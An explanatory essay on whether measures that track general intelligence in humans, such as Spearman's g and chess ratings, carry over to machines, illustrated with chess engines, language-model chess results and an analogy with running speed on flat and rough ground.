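# Do measures that track intelligence among humans also track it in machines?

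## What do human test scores show, and what is inferred from them about machines?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists have relied on this pattern for more than a century. Because of it, a school can use a vocabulary test or a page of number puzzles to predict roughly how a pupil will do in subjects the test didn't cover. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) test their systems mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, in fields such as mathematics, programming or general knowledge. Some of these tasks come straight from human exams, and people may conclude from a high score that the system has general ability, as they would for a human candidate. Whether that conclusion is sound for a machine depends on what the human scores show.

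Human test scores show a set of correlations. A correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two scores rise and fall together across a population. It is a property of the population, so a single pupil's marks in French and English have no correlation.

### Spearman's schoolboys

Suppose five pupils rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in French and, listed in the same order, 2, 3, 1, 4 and 5 in English. The average rank is 3, so their distances from the average are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 in French and −1, 0, −2, 1 and 2 in English. To calculate the correlation, r, we multiply each pupil's two distances together and add the results, which gives 2 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 7. We then divide by the square root of the two sums of squared distances multiplied together, which is √(10 × 10) = 10. So r is 0.7, which is high even though the pupil who came third in French came top in English. Pupils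 who are on the same side of the average in both subjects raise r, and pupils who are above it in one and below it in the other lower r.

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman did this arithmetic on 22 real pupils, all boys at a preparatory school. He compared their ranks in four school subjects, in musical talent, and in how small a difference in pitch they could hear between two tones. He adjusted the school ranks for age. The subject he called "English" covered all lessons taught in that language, including history and geography.

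| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

French and English marks correlate at 0.67, so a boy's English mark accounts for about 45% of the variance in French marks (the average squared distance from the mean). That share is the square of the correlation, as Spearman explained in a footnote, though some popular accounts give it as 67%. Someone who guesses a boy's French rank from his English rank will still make errors about three quarters as large as those of someone who guesses without it. This leaves room for plenty of exceptions, and Spearman mentioned that the best musician in the school was far from the top in his other work.

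A sample of twenty-two boys is weak evidence for a law of the mind, but the finding has lasted because other researchers kept replicating it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the later evidence and describes the pattern as robust across test batteries, populations and cultures.

### One factor behind many tests

All fifteen correlations in Spearman's table are positive. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and they usually summarise it by factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of unobserved quantities that would reproduce the observed correlations. When they apply it to a varied set of mental tests, the largest of these quantities is a general one, called the g factor. It tends to account for 40 to 50% of the variance in human test performance, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*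 (2023).

The simplest model has g as the only thing the tests share. Put every score on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and do the same for g. A person's score on test i is then

xᵢ = λᵢ g + eᵢ

where λᵢ is the loading of the test, meaning its correlation with g, and eᵢ is a part that belongs to that test alone and is independent of g and of every other test's own part. To get the correlation between two tests, multiply their scores together and take the average over all the people. Three of the four resulting terms contain at least one of the independent parts, and those average out to zero. What remains is λ₁λ₂ times the average of g², which is 1. Two tests therefore correlate at the product of their loadings. If one test has a loading of 0.8 and the other a loading of 0.7, the model predicts a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

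The model fits Spearman's data on boys fairly well. A factor analysis of his table gives loadings of about 0.88 for French and 0.80 for English, which predict a correlation of 0.71, and he observed 0.67. For mathematics and pitch, the predicted correlation is about 0.50 and the observed correlation is 0.45.

The share of variance that g explains also indicates how well one skill predicts another. If g accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance, then two typical tests correlate at about 0.4 to 0.5, and each accounts for only 16 to 25% of the variance in the other. A single test predicts g better than it predicts any other single test, and a battery of tests predicts g much better still. Krakauer cites work in which g factors from independently built batteries correlated above 0.95, and notes that g predicts job performance, education and health. Most of the human measure's usefulness comes from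 combining many tests.

None of this identifies a thing in the head that g refers to. A 2007 essay in Cato Unbound rejects what it calls the "fundamental intuition" that tests which correlate must have one underlying cause. Spearman's own wording allowed for more than one function, since he wrote of one fundamental function "(or group of functions)". His critic Godfrey Thomson went further and, as *A gaggle of g's* recounts, called the general factor "a mathematical, not a psychological phenomenon". Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity, which hardly anyone disputes, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain it.

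### Two things called general intelligence

The term "general intelligence" is also ambiguous in a way that matters more for machines. It can refer to the g factor, which describes differences among people, so a person's g score is a position relative to others. It can also refer to a capacity nearly everyone has, which lets humans but not chimpanzees learn languages, trades and card games that none of their ancestors encountered. A person near the bottom of the g distribution can usually still hold a conversation, cook a meal and find their way across an unfamiliar town.

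Psychologists have argued about this confusion in their own field. In 2004 Satoshi Kanazawa proposed that g evolved as a mechanism typical of the whole species. Borsboom and Dolan objected in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation* (2006) that the evidence for g concerns individual differences and does not support g as a universal mechanism. Kanazawa replied that adaptations also vary between individuals, just as all humans walk on two legs but some run faster than others. In *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be integrated the way Kanazawa (2010) suggested*, Penke, Borsboom and colleagues called it an error to treat g as a measure of the capacity all humans share.

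They seem to be right, because correlations are calculated from how far each person's scores are from the average. If everyone has an ability to the same degree, every distance is zero and the ability drops out of the calculation, however important it is. For example, if every runner has two legs, differences in their race times can't show that running depends on legs.

Researchers still dispute how closely g and the shared capacity are connected. *General Intelligence and Evolutionary Adaptation* (2017) describes a realist camp that ties the abilities behind g to physical functions of the brain that natural selection shaped. The same article cites the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who thought differences in g probably had most to do with the speed and efficiency of processing. If Jensen was right, g is closer to a measure of how well the shared capacity works than of what it can do.

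The correlation between abilities across a group does not show how broad each member's abilities are. Four pocket calculators might do 10, 20, 30 and 40 sums a second, and the same numbers of square roots, because the faster ones have faster chips. Their speeds at sums and roots would correlate at exactly 1, a stronger relation than any in human testing, but none of the four could do anything except arithmetic. Four workers who have each learned both translation and carpentry could score 91 and 91, 91 and 89, 89 and 91, and 89 and 89. The correlation would be exactly 0, even though all four are good at both trades. With more workers, the example could cover twenty trades with the same result.

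*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), an influential AI paper, makes a similar point with athletes. It argues that results across athletic tests would correlate, and that factor analysis would extract a "physical g factor" that matches the everyday idea of fitness. The paper then raises the question of how general human intelligence is. Fitness scores could not answer the equivalent question about bodies, because they rank people from fit to unfit and leave out everything that no human body can do, such as breathing underwater.

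For a single system, the useful term is generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do or learn. Much discussion of "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, confuses generality with other things. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* notes that computer scientists commonly use AGI for a level of ability, roughly the human level, and cites a 2024 proposal by Gignac and Szodorai to tie the term to the positive manifold instead. The proposal would bring AI into line with psychology, but a positive manifold is a property of a population. No machine could have one by itself, so the term would no longer describe what a particular new system can do, which is what most people want to know.

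### The inference in premises

The step from human scores to a machine usually goes by too quickly for anyone to check it. Written out, it looks like this:

1. Among humans, those who are good at X tend to have high general ability.
2. This machine is good at X.
3. So this machine probably has high general ability.

Chess is the best-known example of a skill that tracks intelligence in people but not necessarily in machines. Spearman's data supply a clearer one, the ability to hear small differences in pitch. This correlated with all four school subjects, at 0.45 to 0.66, and after correcting for measurement error he put its correlation with general intelligence at 0.94. He thought a few minutes with a monochord, a one-stringed instrument, was almost as good a sign of ability as a boy's place in the arithmetic class. A cheap electronic guitar tuner can distinguish tones finely enough to compete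 with any boy in the school, but nobody would infer from this that it could do well in Classics.

We can accept Spearman's statement about humans, and the tuner does have the skill, but the conclusion is still false. The argument depends on an unstated premise that the machine belongs to a class in which skill at X goes with general ability. A class here is a set of things built in broadly the same way, such as humans, chess engines or language models (systems trained to predict text and then usually trained further to follow instructions). Transfer is using a correlation measured in one class to draw conclusions about a member of another. It fails for the tuner because a circuit can count vibrations without any of the abilities a boy needs in a Latin lesson.

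No one has to state the premise for human candidates, because it is true of them by default. But the size of a correlation can change from one group of humans to another. Researchers at Columbia University, for example, found an average correlation of only 0.06 between laboratory tests and students' marks. Spearman mostly blamed hurried testing, but he also pointed out that university students are a selected group, more alike in ability than schoolchildren, which by itself makes correlations smaller.

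A second gap is harder to spot because "general ability" has two meanings. Among humans, it means ranking high relative to other people, but most readers will take the conclusion about the machine to mean that it can do many kinds of tasks. Confusing the two does no harm when the candidate is human, since nearly every candidate already has that broad capacity and a high g score comes on top of it. A machine may lack it. If researchers showed that X correlates with a general factor among machines, it would follow that a machine good at X probably ranks high among machines, as the fastest calculator does among calculators. We still wouldn't know how much any of those machines can do.

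Both gaps also affect inferences from failure. A person who cannot count the letters in a short word probably has wider difficulties, but we can't use the correlation among humans to infer whether a machine that fails the same task does too.

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), which set out a formal definition of machine intelligence, reported that psychologists cite the correlations among human abilities as evidence for a very general mental ability, g, and that some of them define intelligence as g. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues drew on the human findings more directly in 2021, when they looked for g in machines by running factor analysis on the results of machine experiments. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) criticises this approach, arguing that factor analysis cannot establish a unique causal structure in machines any more than it can in people, and that the choice of tasks carries over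 human judgements about which abilities count.

Both criticisms count against treating the resulting factor as a cause. They count less against the measurement itself, because computing correlations across machines tests the missing premise that the human pattern transfers to them, instead of assuming it.

The best case for transfer is that some tasks may be so varied that no narrow method could manage them, so anything that succeeds at them, however it is built, must have broad abilities. A long run of unfamiliar problems from several professions might be such a task, though pitch discrimination plainly is not. Bubeck and colleagues made a well-known claim of roughly this form when, as Krakauer recalls, they saw "sparks" of general intelligence in the language model GPT-4's ability to solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. The standard reply, which Krakauer attributes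 to François Chollet, is that enough training data can produce skill at a benchmark without any general capacity to reason. The disagreement is then about whether a narrow method could succeed at the tasks, and human statistics such as the r = 0.67 among schoolboys have no bearing on that.

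## Why did skill at chess stop being a sign of general ability?

Engineers have shown that a narrow method can succeed at chess, and by 1997 one had beaten the world champion. Until then, few other activities matched chess's reputation as a test of intellect, although the evidence from humans for that reputation is weaker than most people assume.

### What a chess rating predicts about a person

Chess suits this kind of research because players have an objective score, the Elo rating. It goes up after a win and down after a loss, by more when the result is a surprise. Beginners are below about 800, experts are above 2,000, and the best humans have reached a little over 2,800. If a win counts 1 and a draw ½, a player's expected score in a game is

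E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A player who is 200 points ahead should therefore average 0.76 per game, and one who is 400 points ahead should average 0.91.

Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, pooled 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Chess skill correlated at 0.24 with fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), 0.25 with short-term memory, 0.24 with processing speed and 0.22 with acquired knowledge. Each accounts for only 5 or 6% of the variance in chess skill. These correlations are about half as high as those between two typical mental tests, so a chess rating is a weaker sign of general ability than one ordinary test. Numerical ability had the highest correlation, at 0.35. Visuospatial ability correlated at only 0.13, although it might seem the most useful at a chessboard.

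The link also seems weaker among serious players. The correlation with fluid reasoning was 0.32 in samples of young people but 0.11 in samples of adults. Long practice may make raw ability matter less, but the data can't show this, because all the adults were ranked players and most of the young people weren't. Ranked players, like the Columbia students, are also a selected group, which would lower the correlation anyway. The average correlation with full-scale IQ was only 0.10 across six results, one of which was −0.51 in an elite group of young players. Without that group, the average is 0.24.

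If a player's chess skill is three standard deviations above the average player's and the correlation between chess skill and general ability is 0.24, our best guess is that the player's general ability is 0.24 × 3 = 0.72 standard deviations above the average player's. That is about 11 IQ points, since one standard deviation is 15 points. The uncertainty around that guess has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.24²) = 0.97, compared with 1 if we knew nothing about the player's chess. Almost a quarter of such players would have less general ability than the average player. With the adult correlation of 0.11, the estimated advantage falls to 5 points.

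Those points are added to the average IQ of chess players, which is above 100. *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, a review of research on training, puts players half a standard deviation above non-players, which would give our strong player an IQ of about 118. Players averaged 120.5 in the five studies in the 2016 analysis that reported IQ, which would give about 131. Garry Kasparov, the world champion from 1985 to 2000, had the highest chess rating in the world. He reportedly scored 135 in IQ tests that the German magazine *Der Spiegel* arranged in the 1980s, but about one person in a hundred scores that high.

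Chess skill probably correlates with intelligence because people with more general ability take up chess more often and learn it faster, rather than because chess lessons raise general ability. If so, a good rating is evidence about the person who learned the game. In *Is there a link between chess and intelligence?*, Sala and Gobet describe a trial with nearly 4,000 British children in which chess instruction had no effect on mathematics, literacy or science. They thought the trial had flaws, and their review of earlier studies found moderate gains. But the gains disappeared when the comparison group had a different new activity, such as checkers or sport.

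### What early AI researchers expected

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written one of the first chess programs, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Other founders of artificial intelligence, including Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, also worked on computer chess. According to *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), they hoped that progress in chess would spur progress elsewhere.

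It was reasonable to expect that a machine that played chess well would have general ability. Every strong player until then had been human, and could also hold a conversation and learn a trade. Shannon estimated that chess has around 10⁴³ possible positions, too many for any machine to work through. Human masters examine very few of them, and use judgement to decide which. It seemed likely that a machine would need similar judgement, and that whatever supplied it would be useful outside chess.

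### How an engine chooses a move

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move. The classic design begins with a search, in which the program lists every legal move, then every legal reply to each, and so on, building a tree of possible games. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead (three for each side) leads to about 30⁶, or 729 million, final positions.

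The search has to stop long before most games would end, so the program needs an evaluation, a number for how good each position is where the search stops. Older engines mostly counted material, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and then adjusted for things like an exposed king. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines in the world, now gets the number from a small neural network that its developers trained on chess positions. The program then works back from those positions to the current one, assuming that each side always picks its best move.

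Pruning lets the program skip most of the search. Suppose it has already found that move A leaves it at least half a pawn ahead, whatever the opponent does. It turns to move B, and the first reply it tries wins the opponent a knight. Move B is worth −3 at most, so the program can skip all the other replies to it. *LLM は AGI ではない！* (HokubuRailway, 2026), a post on a Tokyo student club's blog, describes Stockfish as building a tree of moves this way and cutting the branches that can't affect the result. If the program always happens to try the best moves first, pruning reduces the 729 million final positions to about 54,000 without changing the chosen move.

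None of this helps with other tasks. Programmers wrote the rules of chess into the part that lists moves, and the evaluation scores only arrangements of chess pieces. Stockfish accepts only chess positions as input, so nobody can ask it about an essay or a tax return. The search method has wider uses, such as in other board games, but it needs exact rules and a way to score the outcome, which most everyday tasks lack. Kolasani and colleagues also distinguish chess algorithms, some of which have worked elsewhere, from chess engines, which can only play chess.

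Chess skill is a weak sign of general ability even in engines that teach themselves. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by the same procedure, so the procedure is somewhat general, but each game required a separately trained network, and the chess network couldn't play Go. Human beginners learn chess using abilities that also help them in other subjects, while engines play without those abilities.

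IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer built for chess, lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and narrowly won the rematch a year later. It could examine over 100 million positions a second. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic researcher tunes chess software to turn a 200 MHz Pentium Pro* describes an experiment that suggests beating a champion doesn't require that much computing power. Nicholas Carlini adapted Stockfish to run on a 1995 PC with 64 MB of memory, where it reached a rating of about 2,850 with one second per move and almost 3,200 with thirty. At 3,200 it should average about 0.91 points per game against Kasparov at his best, although engine and human ratings are only roughly comparable.

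Carlini also tried Crafty, an engine from 1996, on the same PC. With ten seconds per move, Crafty reached 2,400 and Stockfish reached 3,100. The 700-point difference came entirely from better chess software, which didn't make the PC more useful for anything else.

Stockfish has weaknesses even within chess. In positions called fortresses, the weaker side has a defense that the opponent's extra pieces can never break through. A human can often see at a glance that the game is a draw. Stockfish may keep scoring it as a clear win until its search reaches the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Some people conclude that Stockfish lacks a general understanding of chess.

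A good reply is that fortresses are rare and the engine's developers could probably fix the problem. They accept changes that hold up over many games of self-play, and detecting fortresses hasn't added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. But this also means that an engine's rating reflects how well it plays the positions that usually come up in games. Even a rating far above any human's is a poor guide to how it will play a position unlike those.

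### Broad systems that play badly

Language models, by contrast, could write software and answer questions in law and medicine by 2025, but many still couldn't beat a chess opponent that moved at random. Kolasani and colleagues had each model play 30 games as Black against such an opponent, and let it ask for the current board and a list of legal moves. The 29 models that answered without extended reasoning won 0.7% of their games on average, and 72% of their games ended because they failed to follow the instructions. The 15 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, won 45%. OpenAI's o3 won every game against the random opponent at medium effort. At low effort, against a chess engine set to beginner levels, its estimated rating was only 758.

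Some of this weakness came from the format. When the researchers supplied the board and the legal moves automatically, so that the model only had to choose a move, one small OpenAI model's score rose by over 20 percentage points. The test therefore measures both chess skill and the ability to follow the test's procedure.

The company Kaggle used a simpler format for its exhibition tournament in August 2025. The models exchanged moves as text, with no tools and, as Chessdom reported, no check on whether a move was legal. McShane (2025), in *LLM chess*, called the standard of play "woeful". In the final, o3 and xAI's Grok 4 started with a normal Sicilian defence, but o3 gave away its queen on move 12 and Grok 4 lost its queen four moves later. McShane suspected the openings were sensible because the models were repeating games from their training data.

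*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) later tested that suspicion by giving models 1,500 positions of three kinds. Some came from well-known openings that had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Others were reached by ten random moves for each side, excluding any position in the database. The rest had pieces placed at random on the board. The researchers then counted the illegal moves each model made at its lowest reasoning setting.

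| Illegal moves | Well-known positions | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Leela Chess Zero (engine) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A bishop moves the same way in all three columns, so someone who knows how it moves should have little trouble moving it legally on a strange board. However, the researchers had no human players for comparison, and they counted the roughly 14% of Claude's answers that were in an invalid format as illegal moves. More reasoning helped GPT-5 a lot with every kind of position, but it still lost about three pawns' worth of value per move on the scattered boards, compared with about a tenth of a pawn in the familiar positions. Each illegal move counted as a loss of ten pawns.

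Results like these go out of date quickly. *ChessArena* (2026) found that none of 13 language models could beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs. Several newer models have ratings well above Maia-1100's on chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a table that uses the scale of the chess site Lichess, where numbers tend to be higher than official ones. These are some of its figures from November 2026:

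| Player | Released | Rating | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | Nov 2026 | 2243 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high effort) | Sep 2026 | 1996 | 61 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Sep 2023 | 1643 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high effort) | Jul 2026 | 1587 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 (low effort, its best result) | Apr 2026 | 523 | 47 |
| Random mover | n/a | 400 | 2003 |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 6 | 204 |

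The top rating is based on only 13 games, and its 95% interval runs from 2038 to 2449. Ratings also depend heavily on the set-up. Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated 2178 in this table, but Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists it at 1869 on a second leaderboard and 1511 on the LLM Chess leaderboard. Illegal moves have become rare in ordinary games, but they still happen. GPT-6 Astra's first attempt at a move is legal 99.5% of the time, which leaves roughly an 18% chance of at least one illegal attempt over a 40-move game.

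The oddest entry is GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an old model that can do far less than GPT-5.5 in almost every other field but scores over 1,100 points higher at chess. This is probably partly because OpenAI built it to continue text instead of holding a conversation, and a list of chess moves is text it can continue. Any chess games in its training data probably helped too. *ChessArena* similarly found that training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on chess brought it close to much larger reasoning models. So in language models too, specific training can raise chess skill without a matching rise in general ability.

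A machine can play chess well without having broad abilities, as Stockfish does, or have broad abilities without playing well, as GPT-5.5 does. These two examples don't show how often chess skill and broad ability occur together. A general system can be good at chess, and the models at the top of the table would beat most casual players. A poor result is also weak evidence against generality, since many capable people have never learned the rules.

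A single system can also be good at chess and language for unrelated reasons. In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, a language model that plays chess at a rating of 2,697 and explains its moves in words. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) reports that Queen contains a network from Leela Chess Zero that reads the board and is rated 2,987 by itself. When the researchers removed that network, the remaining language model lost all 32 of its games.

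## What does the comparison with speed on flat and rough ground show?

People who run fast on flat ground also tend to be fast on rough ground. A coach who has timed strangers on a track can make a fair guess at who would do well on a mountain path. A racing car is faster than any of them on a road, but it can't cross a field of boulders. Like Stockfish, it does one thing better than any human, using methods that are of little use for anything else.

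### Putting numbers on it

These speeds are invented. "Rough" means a field of boulders, and the last column comes from a straight line fitted to the five runners only.

| | Flat (km/h) | Rough (km/h) | Rough speed predicted from the runners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner A | 10 | 8 | 7.4 |
| Runner B | 12 | 7 | 8.4 |
| Runner C | 14 | 11 | 9.4 |
| Runner D | 16 | 9 | 10.4 |
| Runner E | 18 | 12 | 11.4 |
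| Racing car | 200 | 0 | 102.4 |
| Train | 150 | 0 | 77.4 |
| Tracked vehicle | 60 | 30 | 32.4 |
| Legged robot | 6 | 4 | 5.4 |

Among the runners, the two speeds correlate at 0.76, and the line that fits them best is

rough speed = 2.4 + 0.5 × flat speed

This prediction is off by at most 1.6 km/h for a runner, but it gives the racing car a speed of 102 km/h across the boulders, where the car can't move.

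A line based on speeds of 10 to 18 km/h can't be relied on to predict anything at 200 km/h, but its predictions can fail inside that range too. A delivery robot on small hard wheels might do 16 km/h on a pavement, the same as runner D. The line predicts that it would do 10.4 km/h on rough ground, but boulders would stop it.

The correlation is −0.45 among the four machines and −0.36 across all nine entries. Someone who saw the nine pairs of numbers without labels would conclude that those faster on flat ground tend to be somewhat slower on rough ground, which is wrong about the runners.

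We can't learn much about machines from the correlation of −0.45 either, because it depends on which machines are in the table. Without the tracked vehicle, it would be −0.97. If we replaced the racing car and the train with a trail motorcycle that does 90 km/h on the flat and 40 on the rough, it would be above 0.99. The runners all have the same kind of body, whereas "machine" covers almost anything people have built, so there is no single correlation. A narrower class, such as off-road vehicles, might have a stable one.

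The runners' line is also fairly accurate for two of the machines. It predicts 32.4 km/h for the tracked vehicle, which goes 30, and 5.4 for the legged robot, which goes 4. Someone who had tested only those two might conclude that the human pattern transfers to machines. So the example proves that transfer can fail, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular AI system is more like the racing car or the tracked vehicle.

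### Why the two speeds go together in runners

A runner uses the same heart, lungs and leg muscles on both surfaces, so anything that improves them tends to raise both speeds. Rough ground also takes balance and careful footwork, which is one reason the correlation is below 1. *Transition by head-on collision* (Jayaram, Mongeau and colleagues, 2018) describes cockroaches that use the same body to run at over a metre per second and to get up a wall by crashing into it. Their shape and flexible bodies help turn the crash into a climb, so they don't slow down before they hit the wall.

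A racing car is fast because it has a powerful engine, smooth tyres and a low body. The engine would be some help on boulders, but the tyres and low body stop the car from crossing them. Other factors limit speed on rough ground. *From cockroaches to tanks* (Kott, Gart and Pusey, 2021) mentions a NATO model of vehicle mobility in which dozens of constraints can limit speed, including the soil, the vehicle's shape and how much shaking the driver can stand. Few of these constraints matter on a good road.

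Designers can also give up one ability to get more of another. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, imagines minds with social, spatial and scientific ability, each scored from 0 to 100. It supposes that minds with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) would all take the same effort to build. If a mind's power is the product of its three scores, these minds have powers of 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most lopsided one gives the most power for the same effort. Social and spatial ability correlate at −0.69 across these minds. The numbers are made up, and real AI systems might not face such a trade-off, but the example shows how sensible engineering could produce the opposite of the human pattern. A commenter in the same discussion wrote that the human correlation "need not exist for AIs".

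*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that generality also comes in degrees. In the table, the tracked vehicle is less than a third as fast as the racing car on flat ground, but it can go to more places.

### The sports quotient

The comparison can be extended to sport as a whole. Commenters under the 2014 post discussed a "sports quotient", an imaginary equivalent of IQ for overall sporting ability. One argument against taking such a score seriously is that top athletes specialise. *The Myth Of General Intelligence*, a blog post, points out that the Olympics has dozens of speed events, on a track, over obstacles and through water, and that nobody wins them all.

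But a correlation doesn't require anyone to win everything. In the table, runner D is second on flat ground and third on rough ground, and r is still 0.76. Olympic finalists are also a highly selected group, and such selection lowers correlations, as it did among the Columbia students and the ranked chess players.

One commenter thought a sports quotient obviously exists. If one person weighs 500 pounds and another 150, we know who would probably win at tennis, sprinting, basketball and football. A bad leg would make someone worse at nearly every sport. Others disputed particular sports, such as wrestling, which the heavier person might win. The first commenter's view still seems right. General fitness is real among people, and a school picking pupils for a sport it had never tested could reasonably choose the fittest.

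Robin Whitty, of South Bank University, was less impressed by composites. In a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, he compared g to athletic ability and asked who, apart from competition judges and bookmakers, spends time measuring it. He thought researchers had made progress by studying the parts. His objection is good if the aim is to find out how minds work, but weaker if the aim is prediction, as it is for bookmakers.

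For machines, a single number can leave out large differences between abilities. *Confused as to usefulness of 'consciousness' as a concept*, another LessWrong post, calls intelligence a "lossy compression" of countless facts about who succeeds at what, meaning a summary that loses detail. We could compress each row of the table into the average of its two speeds. The runners would score between 9 and 15, and their order would be a fair guide to who is quicker on either surface. The tracked vehicle would score 45 and the racing car 100, so the car would rank as the best all-round mover in the table even though it failed on rough ground.

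*contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq*, a post written when GPT-4 was the leading language model, makes a similar argument with a hypothetical "football quotient" test, which has a written part on the rules and a physical part on the pitch. Among American adults the two scores would probably correlate, because people who play the game learn its rules. The post suggests that GPT-4 might reach the 99th percentile on the written part, but it couldn't take the physical part at all. A trained monkey might manage the physical part but would fail the written one. The post attributes the correlation among humans to their roughly shared architecture, including sight, long-term memory, language and control of their limbs, which means that nearly anyone who can sit the written test can also kick a ball.

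### A formula for cockroaches and tanks

It would be wrong to conclude that no regularity found in animals ever holds for machines. Kott and colleagues found one that does. In the 1980s Heglund had proposed a formula for the mechanical power an animal needs to move at a given speed, based on animals of up to 70 kg. They compared it with data on trucks, tanks and other vehicles as well as more animals. For everything from a 1-gram cockroach to a 35,000 kg tank, a simple version works nearly as well as their own best formula:

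power in watts ≈ 1.01 × mass in kilograms × speed in metres per second

A 600 kg horse and a 600 kg vehicle, both moving at 2 metres per second, should each need about 1,200 watts. Kott and colleagues fitted one line to the animals and another to the vehicles, and found no statistically significant difference between the lines.

Heglund's formula accounted for 98.8% of the variance in power, measured on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a tenfold increase. The range of power is so wide that large errors barely lower that figure. The researchers counted an animal or vehicle as an outlier only if the prediction was wrong by a factor of about five or more. Muscle power is harder to measure than engine power, so for animals they used a substitute measure that could be nearly four times too high or half the true value. They claim accuracy only to an order of magnitude. The fastest runner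 in the table is less than twice as fast as the slowest, so a formula this rough would not help rank them.

The relation probably holds across both classes because the same physics applies to both. Anything that travels over the ground has to keep its own weight moving and loses energy as it goes, whether it runs on muscle or diesel. But Kott and colleagues warn against explanations that rely on one cause, and the pattern changes above about 35,000 kg, where power rises roughly with the square root of mass instead of in proportion to it.

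Legged robots are a more awkward exception, because they look the most like animals but fit the researchers' formula worse than a tank does. Two humanoid robots, NASA's Valkyrie and Boston Dynamics' Atlas, used 52 and 60 times the power that the formula predicts. Even the most efficient walking robots used at least three times the predicted power, while some robots on wheels or tracks came close to the prediction. Kott and colleagues attribute much of the excess to missing tendons, which store energy at each step and give it back. A machine can therefore resemble a human or an animal but lack the part that a regularity depends on.

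Legged robots also show that good parts don't guarantee good performance. Max Donelan, who studies how people and animals move, described a comparison of animals and robots in *Why do animals outrun robots?*, a 2024 Simon Fraser University interview. He and his co-authors compared them on power, frame, actuation, sensing and control, and found that the engineered components matched or beat the biological ones on all five. Animals still ran far better overall, and he said that toddlers could easily beat the best football-playing robots. Motor strength was therefore a poor sign of how well a robot ran in 2024, though leg strength is a fair sign of how well a person runs. Robots may have improved since then.

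The formula also relates different quantities from those in the table. It estimates the power a vehicle needs to reach a certain speed, and it has no term for boulders. It would give the same estimate for a racing car and a tracked vehicle with the same mass and speed.

A pattern in human thinking might hold in machines in the same way if it came from something a task requires of anyone or anything that does it. For example, a person or a machine has to store a thousand digits to repeat them in order, so success is evidence of storage in either. Among people, success is also a sign of reasoning ability, but that inference fails for a phone, just as the inference from pitch failed for the guitar tuner.

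### Where speed is an easier case than intelligence

Speed has an agreed unit. Twelve km/h means the same for a cockroach, a runner and a train, so we can put them all in one table and see where the prediction goes wrong. Intelligence has no such unit. An IQ only ranks people against each other, so it can't be used to describe a machine until somebody decides how to place the machine on that scale. Researchers also don't agree on what they would be measuring. *The Futility of Intelligence* quotes the psychologist Robert Sternberg's remark that experts asked to define intelligence gave almost as many definitions as there were experts.

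Even with a unit, the same ground can be a different test for different bodies. *Organismal Design and Biomimetics*, a review of what robot designers can learn from animals, notes that obstacles become relatively larger as a robot gets smaller. A bed of fist-sized stones is only slightly bumpy for a tank, but each stone is a large obstacle for a cockroach. If the cockroach is slow there, its size may be the reason, and it might do very well on rough ground with bumps scaled to its body. A mental task can also be hard for one kind of system for reasons that barely affect another. For instance, some of the language models that lost to a chess player making random moves lost because they didn't follow the required format.

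Anyone can look at a racing car's wheels and low body and predict that it can't cross boulders. We can't predict a language model's failures in the same way by looking at its billions of numerical settings, so we have to rely much more on tests.

Finally, some AI systems can make tools for tasks they do badly, whereas a racing car can't build itself legs for rough ground. A reply to the football post argued that future models which handle images as well as text could write the software for football-playing robots, and so do quite well on the physical part. A language model that plays chess badly could likewise write a chess engine, or run Stockfish, if the rules allowed it. Its score would then depend on whether the test was of the model alone or of the model with its tools.

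## When does a correlation found in one class hold in another?

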